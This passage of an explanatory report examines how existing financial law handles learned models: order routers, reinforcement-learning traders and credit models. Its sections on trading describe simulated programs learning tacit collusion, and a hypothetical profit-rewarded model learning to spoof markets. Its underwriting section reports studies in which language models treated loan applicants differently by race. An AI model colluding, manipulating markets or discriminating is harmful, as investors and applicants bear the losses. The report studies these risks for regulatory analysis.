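In December 2022 the SEC proposed its own best execution rule, Regulation Best Execution. It would have required detailed policies and procedures from all brokers, and additional ones from brokers with conflicts of interest such as payment for order flow (LexBlog, *SEC Formally Withdraws Various Proposed Rules*, 2025). The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 along with the predictive analytics proposal. The SEC kept a companion measure, adopted in 2024, that extended public reports on execution quality to large retail brokers and small orders, though the reports still won't show what each wholesaler gives each broker.

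In June 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the trade-through rule, which generally forbids trading at a worse price than another market is displaying. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026), the SEC reasons that routing technology has improved and that existing best execution duties protect investors well enough without the rule. *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported that changes could come in early 2027.

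In the earlier example, a wholesaler that sold shares at $10.03 while an exchange was offering them at $10.02 would today usually break a definite rule, and a computer could detect it. After the repeal, a regulator would have to show that somebody had not been diligent. Citadel Securities opposes the repeal, arguing that it would make it easier for brokers to bypass the best public quotes and would save only about $250,000 a day in compliance costs, according to CFi.CN's *华尔街巨头Citadel反对SEC废除股票最佳执行规则* (2026), a Chinese news report. The firm's objection carries some weight because it might be expected to welcome more trading away from exchanges. However, it also warned that the repeal could help platforms for tokenised shares, which are potential competitors.

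Regulators still enforce the duty itself on a modest scale. The trading platform Tastytrade agreed to pay FINRA $850,000 over inadequate reviews of its customers' share orders, according to Law360's *FINRA Fines Tastytrade Over Best Execution Rule Compliance*.

### When a learned model chooses the venue

Researchers are already training models to execute trades. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimum Order Execution* (Zakaria, Krauss and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes BlackRock staff, tests one on American markets against two standard methods, which spread a large order evenly over time or in line with trading volume. Beating those methods shows that a model is useful, but not that the broker found the best market for an order.

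FINRA's best-execution rule suits a learned router better than the suitability rule suits a learned adviser, because a broker can compare the prices at each venue every quarter without knowing why the model chose one. But the comparison is less reliable when the model decides which orders each venue receives. Suppose a router sends wholesaler A 9,000 easy orders and 1,000 difficult ones, and sends wholesaler B the opposite mix. A charges $4 for an easy order and $8 for a difficult one, while B charges $3 and $7. A's average is $4.40 and B's is $6.60, so a broker comparing averages would favour A, although B is cheaper for both kinds of order.

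Reviewing each security separately, as the rule requires, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a model may also sort orders by time of day or recent price swings. The firm could send a random 2% of orders to other venues to get a fair comparison, but some customers would then get a price the model predicted would be worse. A broker could reasonably defend this test as part of its diligence, though no regulator has said so.

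Frequent retraining also complicates quarterly reviews. If a firm retrains its router every night, about 63 versions will have handled orders by the time of the review, and the version under review may no longer be in use. One remedy is to set conditions a model must meet before it can trade. *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning* (2026) proposes at least 1,000 completed orders per venue, including those that failed to trade, before a learned router is eligible. The number is an untested starting point, but a firm that adopted such a threshold in writing would at least have a documented standard to show an examiner.

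The Robinhood case suggests that an examiner should also request the list of venues the model may choose from and the goal it was trained to pursue. A model rewarded for the broker's total revenue could learn something close to the 20/80 split without anyone negotiating it. FINRA's *Customer Order Handling* already objects to routing logic that isn't based on execution quality, and it advises firms to update their reviews when technology changes. It does not mention AI or explain how to review a model that keeps changing.

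### The four tests

The duty of best execution applies to both the retail broker and a wholesaler that accepts the order for handling, and neither can avoid it by blaming its software or the other firm. FINRA defines "market" to include venues that don't exist yet. AI agents could widen one gap in the duty. If a customer tells the broker, unprompted, where to send an order, the broker need not look for a better market. A customer's own agent could give that instruction every time, and the agent's developer probably owes no duty of best execution.

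A broker can get a customer a worse price without breaching its duty of best execution, as long as it checked the alternatives and had a reason for its choice. The duty therefore does not cover much of the difference between a $7 and a $46 trading cost. A broker that never compares its results is in breach even if its prices happen to be good.

Violations are easier to prove here than in any of the advice cases, because each trade can be compared with a market benchmark and the broker's records show the price. The SEC could estimate Robinhood's customers' losses, partly from the firm's own analysis. Customers can't judge execution quality from a single order, and the researchers had to make tens of thousands of trades with their own money to measure it.

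Citadel Securities paid about four times the gains it surrendered, about the same ratio as Schwab. The money went to the Treasury, not to the investors who placed the orders. Robinhood's penalty was almost twice its customers' estimated losses and went into a fund for them, but the SEC did not make Robinhood give up the payments it had received. It could also keep accepting them, and in the field test, which began a year later, it had the highest published payment rate of any broker.

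## Trading programs that learn to collude without an agreement

Best execution relies on competition, because a broker can only choose the best of the prices that rival firms offer. If several trading firms each train a program to earn as much as it can, the programs may learn not to compete. Antitrust law bans agreements between rivals, and American law on market manipulation mostly punishes people who meant to mislead. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports simulations in which programs earned much of what a cartel would have earned, although nobody had agreed to collude or intended it.

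### The simulated market

Traders might gain by holding back. Suppose two hedge funds know that a contract that pays $100 on average will pay $106 today. Each contract they buy raises the price by one cent. If the funds compete, each buys 200, the price reaches $104 and each earns $400. If each bought only 150, the price would stop at $103 and each would earn $450. But either fund could then cheat by buying 225, which would earn it about $506 and cut the other's profit to about $338.

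Dou and colleagues built a market with the same incentives, adapting a 1985 model by the economist Albert Kyle. In each round, traders buy and sell a new contract that expires when the round ends. Two informed speculators know what it will pay. Noise traders buy or sell at random. Investors the paper calls information-insensitive buy when the price is below its usual level and sell when it is above, as some retail traders do. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, without knowing who sent what.

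### How the programs learn

The speculators are programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of scores, one for every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the last round's price, what the last contract paid and what the current one will pay. With the grid in the paper, that makes 3,100 situations and 15 order sizes, or 46,500 scores. After each trade, the program updates one of them:

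new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the next situation)

If the old score is 8,000, the trade earns 450 and the best score in the next situation is 8,200, the new score is 8,002.4. Each trade changes a score only slightly, so the table reflects many past trades.

At first the program chooses order sizes at random. It gradually experiments less and picks the size with the highest score more often. It has no information about its rival's orders and cannot send it messages. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and stopped a run only when neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

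### Restraint enforced through prices

When there were few noise traders and many information-insensitive investors, the programs learned to hold back unless the last price had moved sharply. After a sharp move, both traded aggressively in the next round, which cut their profits, and then held back again. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, and human cartels can use one when members can see the market price but not each other's sales.

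The researchers tested this by forcing one program to place a larger order than it had learned to place. That program earned more in that round, and the other earned less. In the next round both traded aggressively and both lost profit. A large enough artificial jump in the noise traders' orders set off the same reaction, but a tiny one had no effect. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' inputs, the collusion disappeared. This is good evidence that the programs used prices to enforce the collusion, even though neither represented the other as a rival.

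### Restraint learned from bad luck

When there is a lot of noise, a program can infer little from prices about what the other program did, so price triggers stop working. The programs still earned more than they would have by competing, which Dou and colleagues attribute to "artificial stupidity".

Suppose a program places a large buy order just as noise traders are also buying heavily. The price jumps, the program takes a big loss, and its score for large orders drops so far that it stops placing them. If good luck pushes the score too high, the program keeps placing large orders and the score returns to its true level. Only scores that are too low persist, and noise affects large orders more, so the programs wrongly stop placing them. Both programs gain because neither trades aggressively against the other.

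| | Little noise | Much noise |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to a rival's larger order | Both trade aggressively in the next round | None |
| Average profit of each speculator | about 54 | about 54 |
| Losses of information-insensitive investors | about 108 | about 88 |
| Losses of noise traders | near zero | about 20 |
| Effect of giving future profits more weight | More collusion | Almost none |

By the model's formulas, each speculator would have earned about 49 by competing and 55 in a perfect cartel, in the model's own units. The programs therefore earned about 10% more than competitors would have, and at least three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. Prices also reflected less of what the speculators knew, and the market became less liquid, meaning that an order of a given size moved the price more. Collusion weakened as the number of speculators grew towards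 nine.

### From the simulation to real markets

The runs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round a second during American trading hours, the shortest would last more than three years and the longest about 8,500. In slides discussing the paper, Hao Yang (2025) asked whether anyone trains a trading program for that long, and whether there is enough data to do it while market conditions keep changing.

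Dou and colleagues reply that hedge funds train such programs in simulated markets before using them. That answers the point about time, but a fund's simulator contains only the rivals the fund has programmed into it, whereas the two programs in the experiment learned by trading against each other. Nobody has shown that restraint learned against a simulated rival would continue against a real one.

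The training time may be a temporary obstacle. According to *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, Frick (2026) found that a newer learning method reached above-competitive prices with much less training than Q-learning, though in a product market. In finance, Lillo and Macrì (2024) had two neural-network programs trade in the same market in *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, and the programs also departed from the competitive outcome.

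In follow-up work that Goldstein (2026) presented at a European Central Bank forum, programs that plan ahead learned to inflate a bubble together and then sell together. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that trading agents built on the same language model may share errors, while markets cope with naive traders partly because those traders' errors are independent. Shared errors could produce the second kind of collusion without any price trigger.

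### Antitrust law without an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Rivals who merely watch each other and keep prices high do not break it, and in 1993 the Supreme Court said that such tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful. One reason is that a court could hardly order a company to ignore what its competitors do.

The columnist Aaron Brown (2025) rejected the experiment's vocabulary on similar grounds in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asking how there could be a secret agreement without an agreement. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour and profits and acknowledge that legal definitions usually emphasise intent, so the dispute is partly about the word "collusion". Brown's objection is stronger against the "stupid" programs. A human trader who lost badly on a large order and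 became cautious would have done nothing wrong, and it isn't obvious why a program that did the same should expose its owner to liability. The price-trigger programs are harder to excuse, because each holds back only while aggressive trading by one would trigger aggressive trading by the other.

Investigators of collusion have traditionally looked for communication between competitors. In 1994 two economists noticed that Nasdaq dealers hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The Justice Department's 1996 case drew on recorded phone calls in which traders pressed others to keep to the convention. If learning programs had produced the same pattern, investigators would have had no such calls to use as evidence.

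Recent American cases on pricing software also depend on contacts between people. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court held that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing program. In November 2025, RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, settled a Justice Department case by agreeing to limit its use of landlords' confidential data. Neither case concerned a trading strategy, or programs that had learned separately to stop competing. Many years without such a case would be weak evidence that the conduct is rare, because there would be no messages or conspirators to reveal it.

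### How prosecutors proved Michael Coscia's intent

Manipulation law offers another route. Its clearest test involving software is the prosecution of Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under Congress's 2010 ban on spoofing, according to Shearman's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Spoofing Conviction Against High-Frequency Trader* (2017). Spoofing means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can trade against it, which makes supply or demand look larger than it is.

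Coscia commissioned two programs from the programmer Jeremiah Park and ran them for about ten weeks in 2011. The Seventh Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017) describes one round of copper trading. The program offered five contracts for sale at $3.2755 a pound, just above the market. It then placed large buy orders at rising prices, which made demand look strong, and the five contracts sold. Next it did the reverse, placing large sell orders for 184 contracts so that it could buy five back at $3.2750. The round took two-thirds of a second and earned about $62.50. Coscia's programs repeated the scheme tens of thousands of times and made him $1.4 million.

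He argued that his orders were real, since anyone could have traded against them, and that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders anyway. The prosecution therefore had to prove what he intended at the moment he placed each large order. It had three kinds of evidence:

- Park testified that Coscia wanted the programs to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market.
- The programs cancelled large orders after a set time, usually some milliseconds, or as soon as part of a large order traded or the small order had gone through.
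- On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders traded but only 0.08% of his large ones.

The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The court upheld the verdict on the evidence as a whole and said that no single item necessarily proved spoofing. Lawyers writing in The Hedge Fund Journal concluded that the decision might not support a conviction on statistics alone.

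### The same trades by a learned model

Suppose a firm rewards a reinforcement-learning program only for profit and lets it place and cancel orders freely. The program discovers that large orders on one side of the market help its small orders on the other side, as long as it cancels the large ones quickly. Its trading record might look just like Coscia's, but nobody would have told it to build a decoy, and no line of code would cancel large orders when they were about to trade. When investigators asked Coscia why his program protected only the large orders, he said it was "just how it was programmed". The jury could disbelieve him because he had ordered the programming, but a firm with a learned model might truthfully give a similar answer.

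This defence would weaken if the firm's compliance staff saw that only 0.08% of large orders traded and left the program running, because prosecutors could then argue that the firm intended the cancellations. An investigator could also replay thousands of market situations through a saved copy of the model and measure how often it lets a large order trade.

The programs in the simulation present a different legal problem from spoofing, because every order is genuine and the speculators profit by trading too little. American law does not generally require a fund to trade on everything it knows, so even if a fund admitted that it wanted its program to hold back, that would not establish manipulation. Proof of an agreement with the other fund would still be missing.

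Courts still apply the spoofing ban strictly to people. The Seventh Circuit held in August 2025 that spoofing is fraud, in a case involving three former JPMorgan traders, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. But that ruling, like the one in Coscia's case, concerned human intent.

### European law on effects

*Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation, defines much market manipulation by its effects. Placing an order counts as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if it is likely to hold a price at an "abnormal or artificial level". The regulator doesn't have to prove intent. To avoid liability, the trader must show both a legitimate reason for the order and that it followed a market practice the regulator has accepted. The regulation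 expressly covers algorithmic strategies, including orders that create a misleading signal and then disappear.

Other parts of the definition do depend on what the person knew, so spreading false information counts only if the person knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. A separate EU directive requires countries to make serious manipulation a crime, but only when it is intentional. A European regulator could therefore fine the firm whose model learned to spoof, while a European prosecutor would face much the same difficulty as an American one.

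The effects test helps less with learned restraint. In the example of the two funds, the contract was worth $106, and its price was $103 instead of $104. A regulator would have to show that $103 was artificial, though the funds sent only genuine orders and neither had a duty to buy more. The regulation also treats cornering a market as manipulation when people do it "in collaboration", which again raises the question of whether there was an agreement. The European Union lists indicators of manipulation in an annex, but they do not by themselves establish it.

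### What scholars propose

Bathaee (2018) argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* that tests of intent depend on evidence about human minds, such as emails and cross-examination, and fail when even a program's developers cannot foresee what it will do. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021) applied the argument to trading and concluded that opaque learning programs could undermine market abuse law through both manipulation and tacit collusion. Fletcher (2021) argued in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* that laws requiring proof of intent do too little to deter manipulation by algorithms. They may even reward a firm for not examining its own program closely, since what the firm learns could be used against it.

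Some lawyers think this overstates how mysterious the software is. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* (Kim, 2023), an article on tort law, argues that calling AI "autonomous" or "unexplainable" can mislead people who are judging whether existing liability rules are adequate. Her point transfers fairly well to trading, where people choose the reward, the inputs and the market, and leave records of those choices. In the experiment, the choice of whether to give the programs the last price determined whether price-trigger collusion arose.

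The mildest reform would be to accept recklessness in place of intent, so that a firm would be liable if it ran a program despite an obvious risk that the program would manipulate the market. Parts of American law already work this way, including the commodities regulator's general ban on deceptive conduct, but the regulator has said that spoofing requires more than recklessness. The reform would also be limited by the need for an obvious risk. It may now be obvious that a profit-seeking program could learn to spoof, but it is much less obvious that two cautious programs are colluding. If the programs' restraint is lawful, being reckless about it would still not be an offence.

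Strict liability would make a firm liable for its program's effects regardless of what it knew, so firms could no longer escape liability by not examining their programs. Bathaee opposed it because it could stifle innovation and shut out smaller firms, and preferred a sliding scale that relaxes the requirements of intent and causation when a program is opaque or runs without supervision. Collusion raises a further objection because the harm comes from two programs together, and either fund's program might have been harmless against a different rival. Strict liability would make a fund liable for harm that depended partly on a rival's design it had never seen.

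A duty to test programs before release seems more promising against spoofing. European firms must already limit the size and price of orders and have controls to ensure that nobody can use their trading systems for market abuse. Testing for collusion is harder, since a firm doesn't have access to its competitors' programs. An exchange or a regulator could run several firms' programs together in a simulated market, force one to trade more aggressively and see whether the others react, as the researchers did. But firms would resist handing over their most valuable secrets, and retraining would soon make the results out of date.

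Simple restrictions on the programs might also backfire. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting a program's memory could prevent price triggers but make it more likely to give up on large orders too early. In Wharton's interview *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein suggested that regulators could influence the conditions that favour collusion, such as the concentration of AI technology and data in a few hands. Those conditions would be matters of market structure, which conduct rules hardly address.

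### The four tests

Manipulation and antitrust law apply to anyone who trades, licensed or not, so they cover more people than the duties of brokers and advisers do. The firm that runs a trading program can be a defendant, though the program itself can't.

Whether the harm counts as a violation depends on what the program learned. If it learned to spoof, that probably breaches the European regulation, but it may not be an offence in the United States until somebody at the firm knows about it. If it learned to hold back from competing, that probably breaches neither the European regulation nor US law without evidence of an agreement or collaboration, even if other investors lose as much as they would have lost to a cartel.

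Order records and replays could make learned spoofing easier to prove in Europe than Coscia's spoofing was in the United States. Learned restraint would be very hard to find, because no single trade looks wrong. The researchers could measure it only because they had built the market and could calculate the competitive profit. Goldstein told Knowledge at Wharton that the machines learn to behave in a way that is hard to detect.

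Coscia's sentence of three years in prison for a gain of $1.4 million was severe by the standards of the earlier cases, but a court can imprison only a person whose intent the prosecution has proved. A firm would have to pay money instead. If a fund earned $54 million where it would have earned $49 million under competition, the regulator would need a credible estimate of the $49 million before it could even take back the extra $5 million.

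## Lending discrimination: Apple Card, Upstart and Earnest

A firm whose trading program learns to spoof may escape liability under American law because nobody at the firm intended it. By contrast, for decades a lender could break federal law through the unequal results of its decisions, regardless of its intent. This made lending law well suited to models that learn their own rules. In July 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator, removed liability for unequal results from its regulation on credit discrimination.

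### Treatment and impact

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to credit of every kind, and the Fair Housing Act to mortgages and other housing transactions. Both forbid discrimination based on race, sex, religion and national origin. The credit law also covers age, marital status and income from public assistance.

Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of one of these characteristics. A lender commits it by using race, or a close proxy for race, as an input to its model. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, describes a close proxy as a variable that has predictive value solely or largely because it correlates with a protected characteristic.

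Disparate impact concerns practices that look neutral. A claim has three steps:

1. The claimant shows that the practice disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay.
3. The claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that would serve the same need with less harm to the group.

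For a credit model, the alternative is usually another version of the same model, with different inputs or training settings.

### Unequal results from a model that never sees race

Suppose a lender trains a model on past loans without race as an input. The model learns that people with long credit histories repay more often, so it approves 90% of applicants with a long history and 30% of those with a short one. Half of the lender's white applicants have long histories, but only a fifth of its Black applicants do, partly because banks turned many of them away in the past. The model therefore approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, although it treats any two people with the same history alike.

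Dividing 42 by 60 gives the adverse impact ratio, 0.70. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. Relman Colfax used a stricter threshold of 0.90 for loans.

The lender's engineers then build a version that gives no extra credit for history beyond the first three years. It approves 61% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.82. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the lender makes 1,110 loans instead of 1,020, and 60 borrowers default instead of 51. If each repaid loan earns $600 and each default costs $6,000, the lender's profit falls from $275,400 to $270,000, or about 2%.

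The law has never settled how much worse an alternative can be before the lender no longer has to switch to it. Relman Colfax's earlier report on Upstart (2022) found no concrete threshold in court decisions or agency guidance. Some courts have required an "equally effective" alternative, and a lender could argue that a 2% loss of profit fails that test. The housing department's 2013 rule required only that another practice could serve the lender's interests, which this one plainly could. Until July 2026, the test in the CFPB's regulation was whether the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means, which a lawyer could argue either way. The regulation no longer requires the lender even to look for the second model if the loans are credit cards or personal loans.

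### Apple Card

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, though they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, re-reviewed both couples' files and raised the wives' limits to match their husbands'.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes how the department, the state's banking regulator, tested the complaint. Its staff ran a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, on underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. The regulator also asked Goldman Sachs to explain its decision on each person who had complained, and the bank identified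 factors such as income, debts or missed payments in every case. Many couples who shared their finances had different credit records, for example because only one spouse's name was on the mortgage. The regulator found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the bank for poor customer service and for making people wait six months to appeal.

The regression is strong evidence against disparate treatment but weaker evidence on disparate impact, because it compares people whose credit histories are already alike. In the example above, applicants with long histories have a 90% chance of approval whatever their race, so the gap between 60% and 42% would disappear once the same method held history constant. Likewise, a woman whose credit file was thin because the mortgage was in her husband's name would be compared with men whose files were equally thin.

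Relman Colfax measured the raw gap in its work on Upstart, reasoning that even a legitimate criterion may have a less discriminatory substitute. By the same reasoning, the Apple Card finding does not settle whether another model could have worked as well for Goldman Sachs while being better for women.

### Upstart

Upstart runs an online platform that uses a machine-learning model to approve and price loans for banks and investors, partly based on applicants' education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that using education data made loans more expensive for people who had attended historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed the claim, but that December it reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine the model. No regulator ordered the review, and Relman Colfax could only make recommendations.

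Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' income. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges with mostly minority students had the same average as the others. The monitor then found no single input likely to be acting as a close proxy for race, but it could not rule out that the model combined several harmless inputs into such a proxy.

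The approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, so the monitor searched for alternative models by dropping inputs and changing training settings, and focused on two of them.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error, in points | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Change in loans that applicants accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lending partners' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |
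| Approval ratio for Black applicants | higher than before | at least 0.90 |

The profit estimates are probably too pessimistic, because they assume that Upstart's existing model was exactly right, and the monitor found that it overpredicted defaults. They also leave out earnings from people who would have repaid but whom the model would refuse. Nobody can measure those earnings directly, since Upstart had repayment records only for people it had approved.

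The monitor thought a court would probably accept Model 2 as an alternative. The error of Upstart's model varied between test samples, and its average over five samples had a standard error of about 10 points. The monitor reasoned that if Upstart was willing to use a model whose error might turn out 10 points higher, it could hardly reject an alternative that was 4.8 points worse. A further test supported this. One alternative was 8.9 points worse than a comparison model on loans from the period used for training, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. That test used a simplified version of Upstart's model, and some information from the later loans had leaked into the alternative's design.

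Upstart answered that the right method was to run both models on the same samples and measure the difference directly. Upstart has the better argument on the statistics. Two models tend to do badly on the same samples, so a steady gap of 5 points between them can be real even if each model's error varies by 20 points. The monitor's range also shrinks as the lender tests more, and it would be odd if running more tests reduced a lender's legal duty. Relman Colfax calculated that with 15 samples the range would be closer to 5 points, which Model 2 would only just meet.

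But the legal test was whether the difference mattered to the business, and a real difference may still be too small to matter. Some lenders keep using a model until its performance falls by 5%, and they would struggle to call a smaller drop unacceptable when accepting it benefits Black applicants. Model 2 was also as good as the original at predicting who would default. Its extra error probably came mostly from predicting early repayment, which costs investors interest but has little to do with whether a borrower can afford the loan.

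Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, never resolved their disagreement, and the monitorship ended in March 2024. Upstart had replaced its model before the analysis was complete, so it never had to decide whether to adopt Model 2. Relman Colfax warned that lenders will rarely adopt an alternative if it must match the original model's score exactly, because they tuned the original to maximize that score. Upstart accepted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold. It told National Mortgage News, in *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, that the racial gap in approvals was "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities". The monitor agreed that such gaps were common in other lenders' models.

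### Earnest

Earnest lends to students and refinances their debts. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to end an investigation by the state's attorney general, but denied breaking the law. The attorney general's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document, lists the allegations.

Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model scored applicants partly on their college's Cohort Default Rate, the share of its former students who had defaulted on federal loans. Applicants could therefore lose points because of other people's defaults, and the attorney general alleged that this was more likely to happen to Black and Hispanic applicants than to white applicants. Until June 2023, another rule automatically refused anyone without at least a green card. The state also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact and gave some applicants inaccurate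 reasons for refusal.

Human judgment caused part of the problem at Earnest. Until 2018, its underwriters could override the model without a written policy on when to do so. An underwriter could, for example, offer better terms to an applicant with a job at a top law firm. According to the attorney general, Earnest designed a later model partly to reproduce decisions made under this system. A model trained on such decisions can turn an underwriter's habits into a consistent rule that nobody can trace to a biased person.

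The settlement is only a modest test of the law, because Massachusetts gave no figures for the disparity and no court examined the evidence. The refinancing model was a scorecard with variables and weights chosen by people, so the press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), slightly overstates the extent to which the case is about artificial intelligence. The remedy goes further than the allegations. Earnest must test its models every year, keep an inventory of them with their settings and dates of use, and save the inputs and prediction for each application. Examiners lacked these records in several of the investment cases.

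### Wider evidence on credit models

Research on larger samples suggests that better prediction does not by itself close the gaps. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared machine learning with a simpler statistical model on American mortgages. The machine learning model was more accurate, but Black and Hispanic borrowers gained less from it than white borrowers did. This was mainly because it fitted the link between borrowers' finances and default more flexibly, and less because it could infer their race.

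Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021) found that credit scores predict default less accurately for minority and low-income applicants, largely because their credit files contain less information, a problem that a better algorithm can do little to fix.

Replacing people with software hasn't clearly caused harm overall either. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) estimated that Black and Latino borrowers paid over $450 million a year more than equally risky white borrowers for certain mortgages. The price gaps at online lenders were about the same as at other lenders for one major type of mortgage and smaller for some loans of another type.

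### The trouble with policing inputs

In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), the law professor Talia Gillis argued that restricting a machine-learning model's inputs fails to keep race out of its decisions. She used real mortgage data to simulate a lender that prices loans by algorithm. Leaving out race did not keep it from affecting prices, because the other inputs carried much of the same information. Removing those proxies too was hardly practical, since so many variables correlate with race to some degree. Letting a model use a protected characteristic can even narrow price gaps between groups, for example if a short credit history predicts default less strongly in one group than in another.

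Gillis wanted regulators to run a lender's model on a set of applicants and compare what different groups would be offered.

Checking inputs can still work for simple models. Massachusetts could order Earnest to drop the Cohort Default Rate, and an examiner can check the scorecard to confirm its removal. Gillis's argument applies to models with hundreds of inputs, any of which can partly replace another.

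A test of lending outcomes also needs a standard for which gaps between groups are acceptable. Even a lender that predicted default perfectly would approve two groups at different rates if their incomes and savings differed, so a gap in approval rates can't be unlawful in itself. The third step of a disparate impact claim provides a workable standard because it compares the lender's model with others the lender could have used, but the Upstart dispute shows that this comparison still leaves much to argue about.

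The hardest objection to answer is that choosing a model to narrow racial gaps is itself a way of deciding by race. Each of Relman Colfax's alternative models treated applicants the same regardless of race. But the monitor chose among the models by looking at their racial results, and a court hostile to such choices might object.

### Language models as underwriters

A bank that uses a language model to assess applications takes on a further risk, because the model has learned associations from its training text that are unrelated to the bank's own loans. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial models on real mortgage applications, changing the stated race and credit score. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often than white applicants with identical finances. On average,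 a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher for the same chance of approval. Telling the models to avoid bias almost eliminated the gap in approvals.

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic found a different pattern in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They asked Claude 2.0, a model developed by the company, to decide hypothetical cases, including loans. The model tended to favour women and non-white people and to disfavour people over 60. Again, changing the instructions reduced the differences.

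Developers have since replaced the models in both experiments, and a sensible lender would not state an applicant's race in the file, though a name or address may hint at it. The results still show that a lender can't guess the direction of the bias and that the wording of an instruction can change it, so a lender would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the instructions.

This failure is easier to detect than the others in this section, since a tester can submit the same application twice with only the race changed. If the answers differ, that looks like disparate treatment, which federal law still forbids. The lender could reply that it never intended the difference, and that defense is more likely to succeed under the CFPB's new reading of the law.

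### How the law narrowed without mentioning AI

In 2023 the CFPB and three other federal agencies declared that existing law applies to AI as it does to any other practice, as Phillips and Conner recount in *Financial Regulatory Agencies*. The agencies were right, so narrowing existing law also narrows it for AI.

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", that told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. Its stated reason was that the threat of such claims pushes businesses to consider race to avoid lawsuits. The order, which does not mention algorithms, also told officials to review pending cases under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

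In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Act. It published the final rule on 22 April 2026 with few changes, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), and the rule took effect on 21 July. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and the CFPB reads those words as excluding the effects of an action, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). The agency also pointed out that the Supreme Court has not accepted disparate impact claims under every discrimination law, as Winthrop & Weinstine note in *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026). The old regulation had cited the Act's legislative history as evidence that Congress wanted an effects test.

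The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which lenders may set up for disadvantaged groups. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) argues that the rule practically eliminates such programmes at for-profit lenders. During its dispute with the monitor, Upstart had proposed a programme that would have offered certain groups lower rates based on where they lived.

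Four organisations, including the National Fair Housing Alliance and BLDS, sued in Washington on 27 May 2026. BLDS is a statistics firm that had worked on the Upstart monitorship and has a commercial interest in lenders testing their models. The plaintiffs didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, which Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, describes as striking. Written arguments will run until 12 January 2027. The blog predicts that the case will eventually reach the Supreme Court and that the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second challenge in a federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

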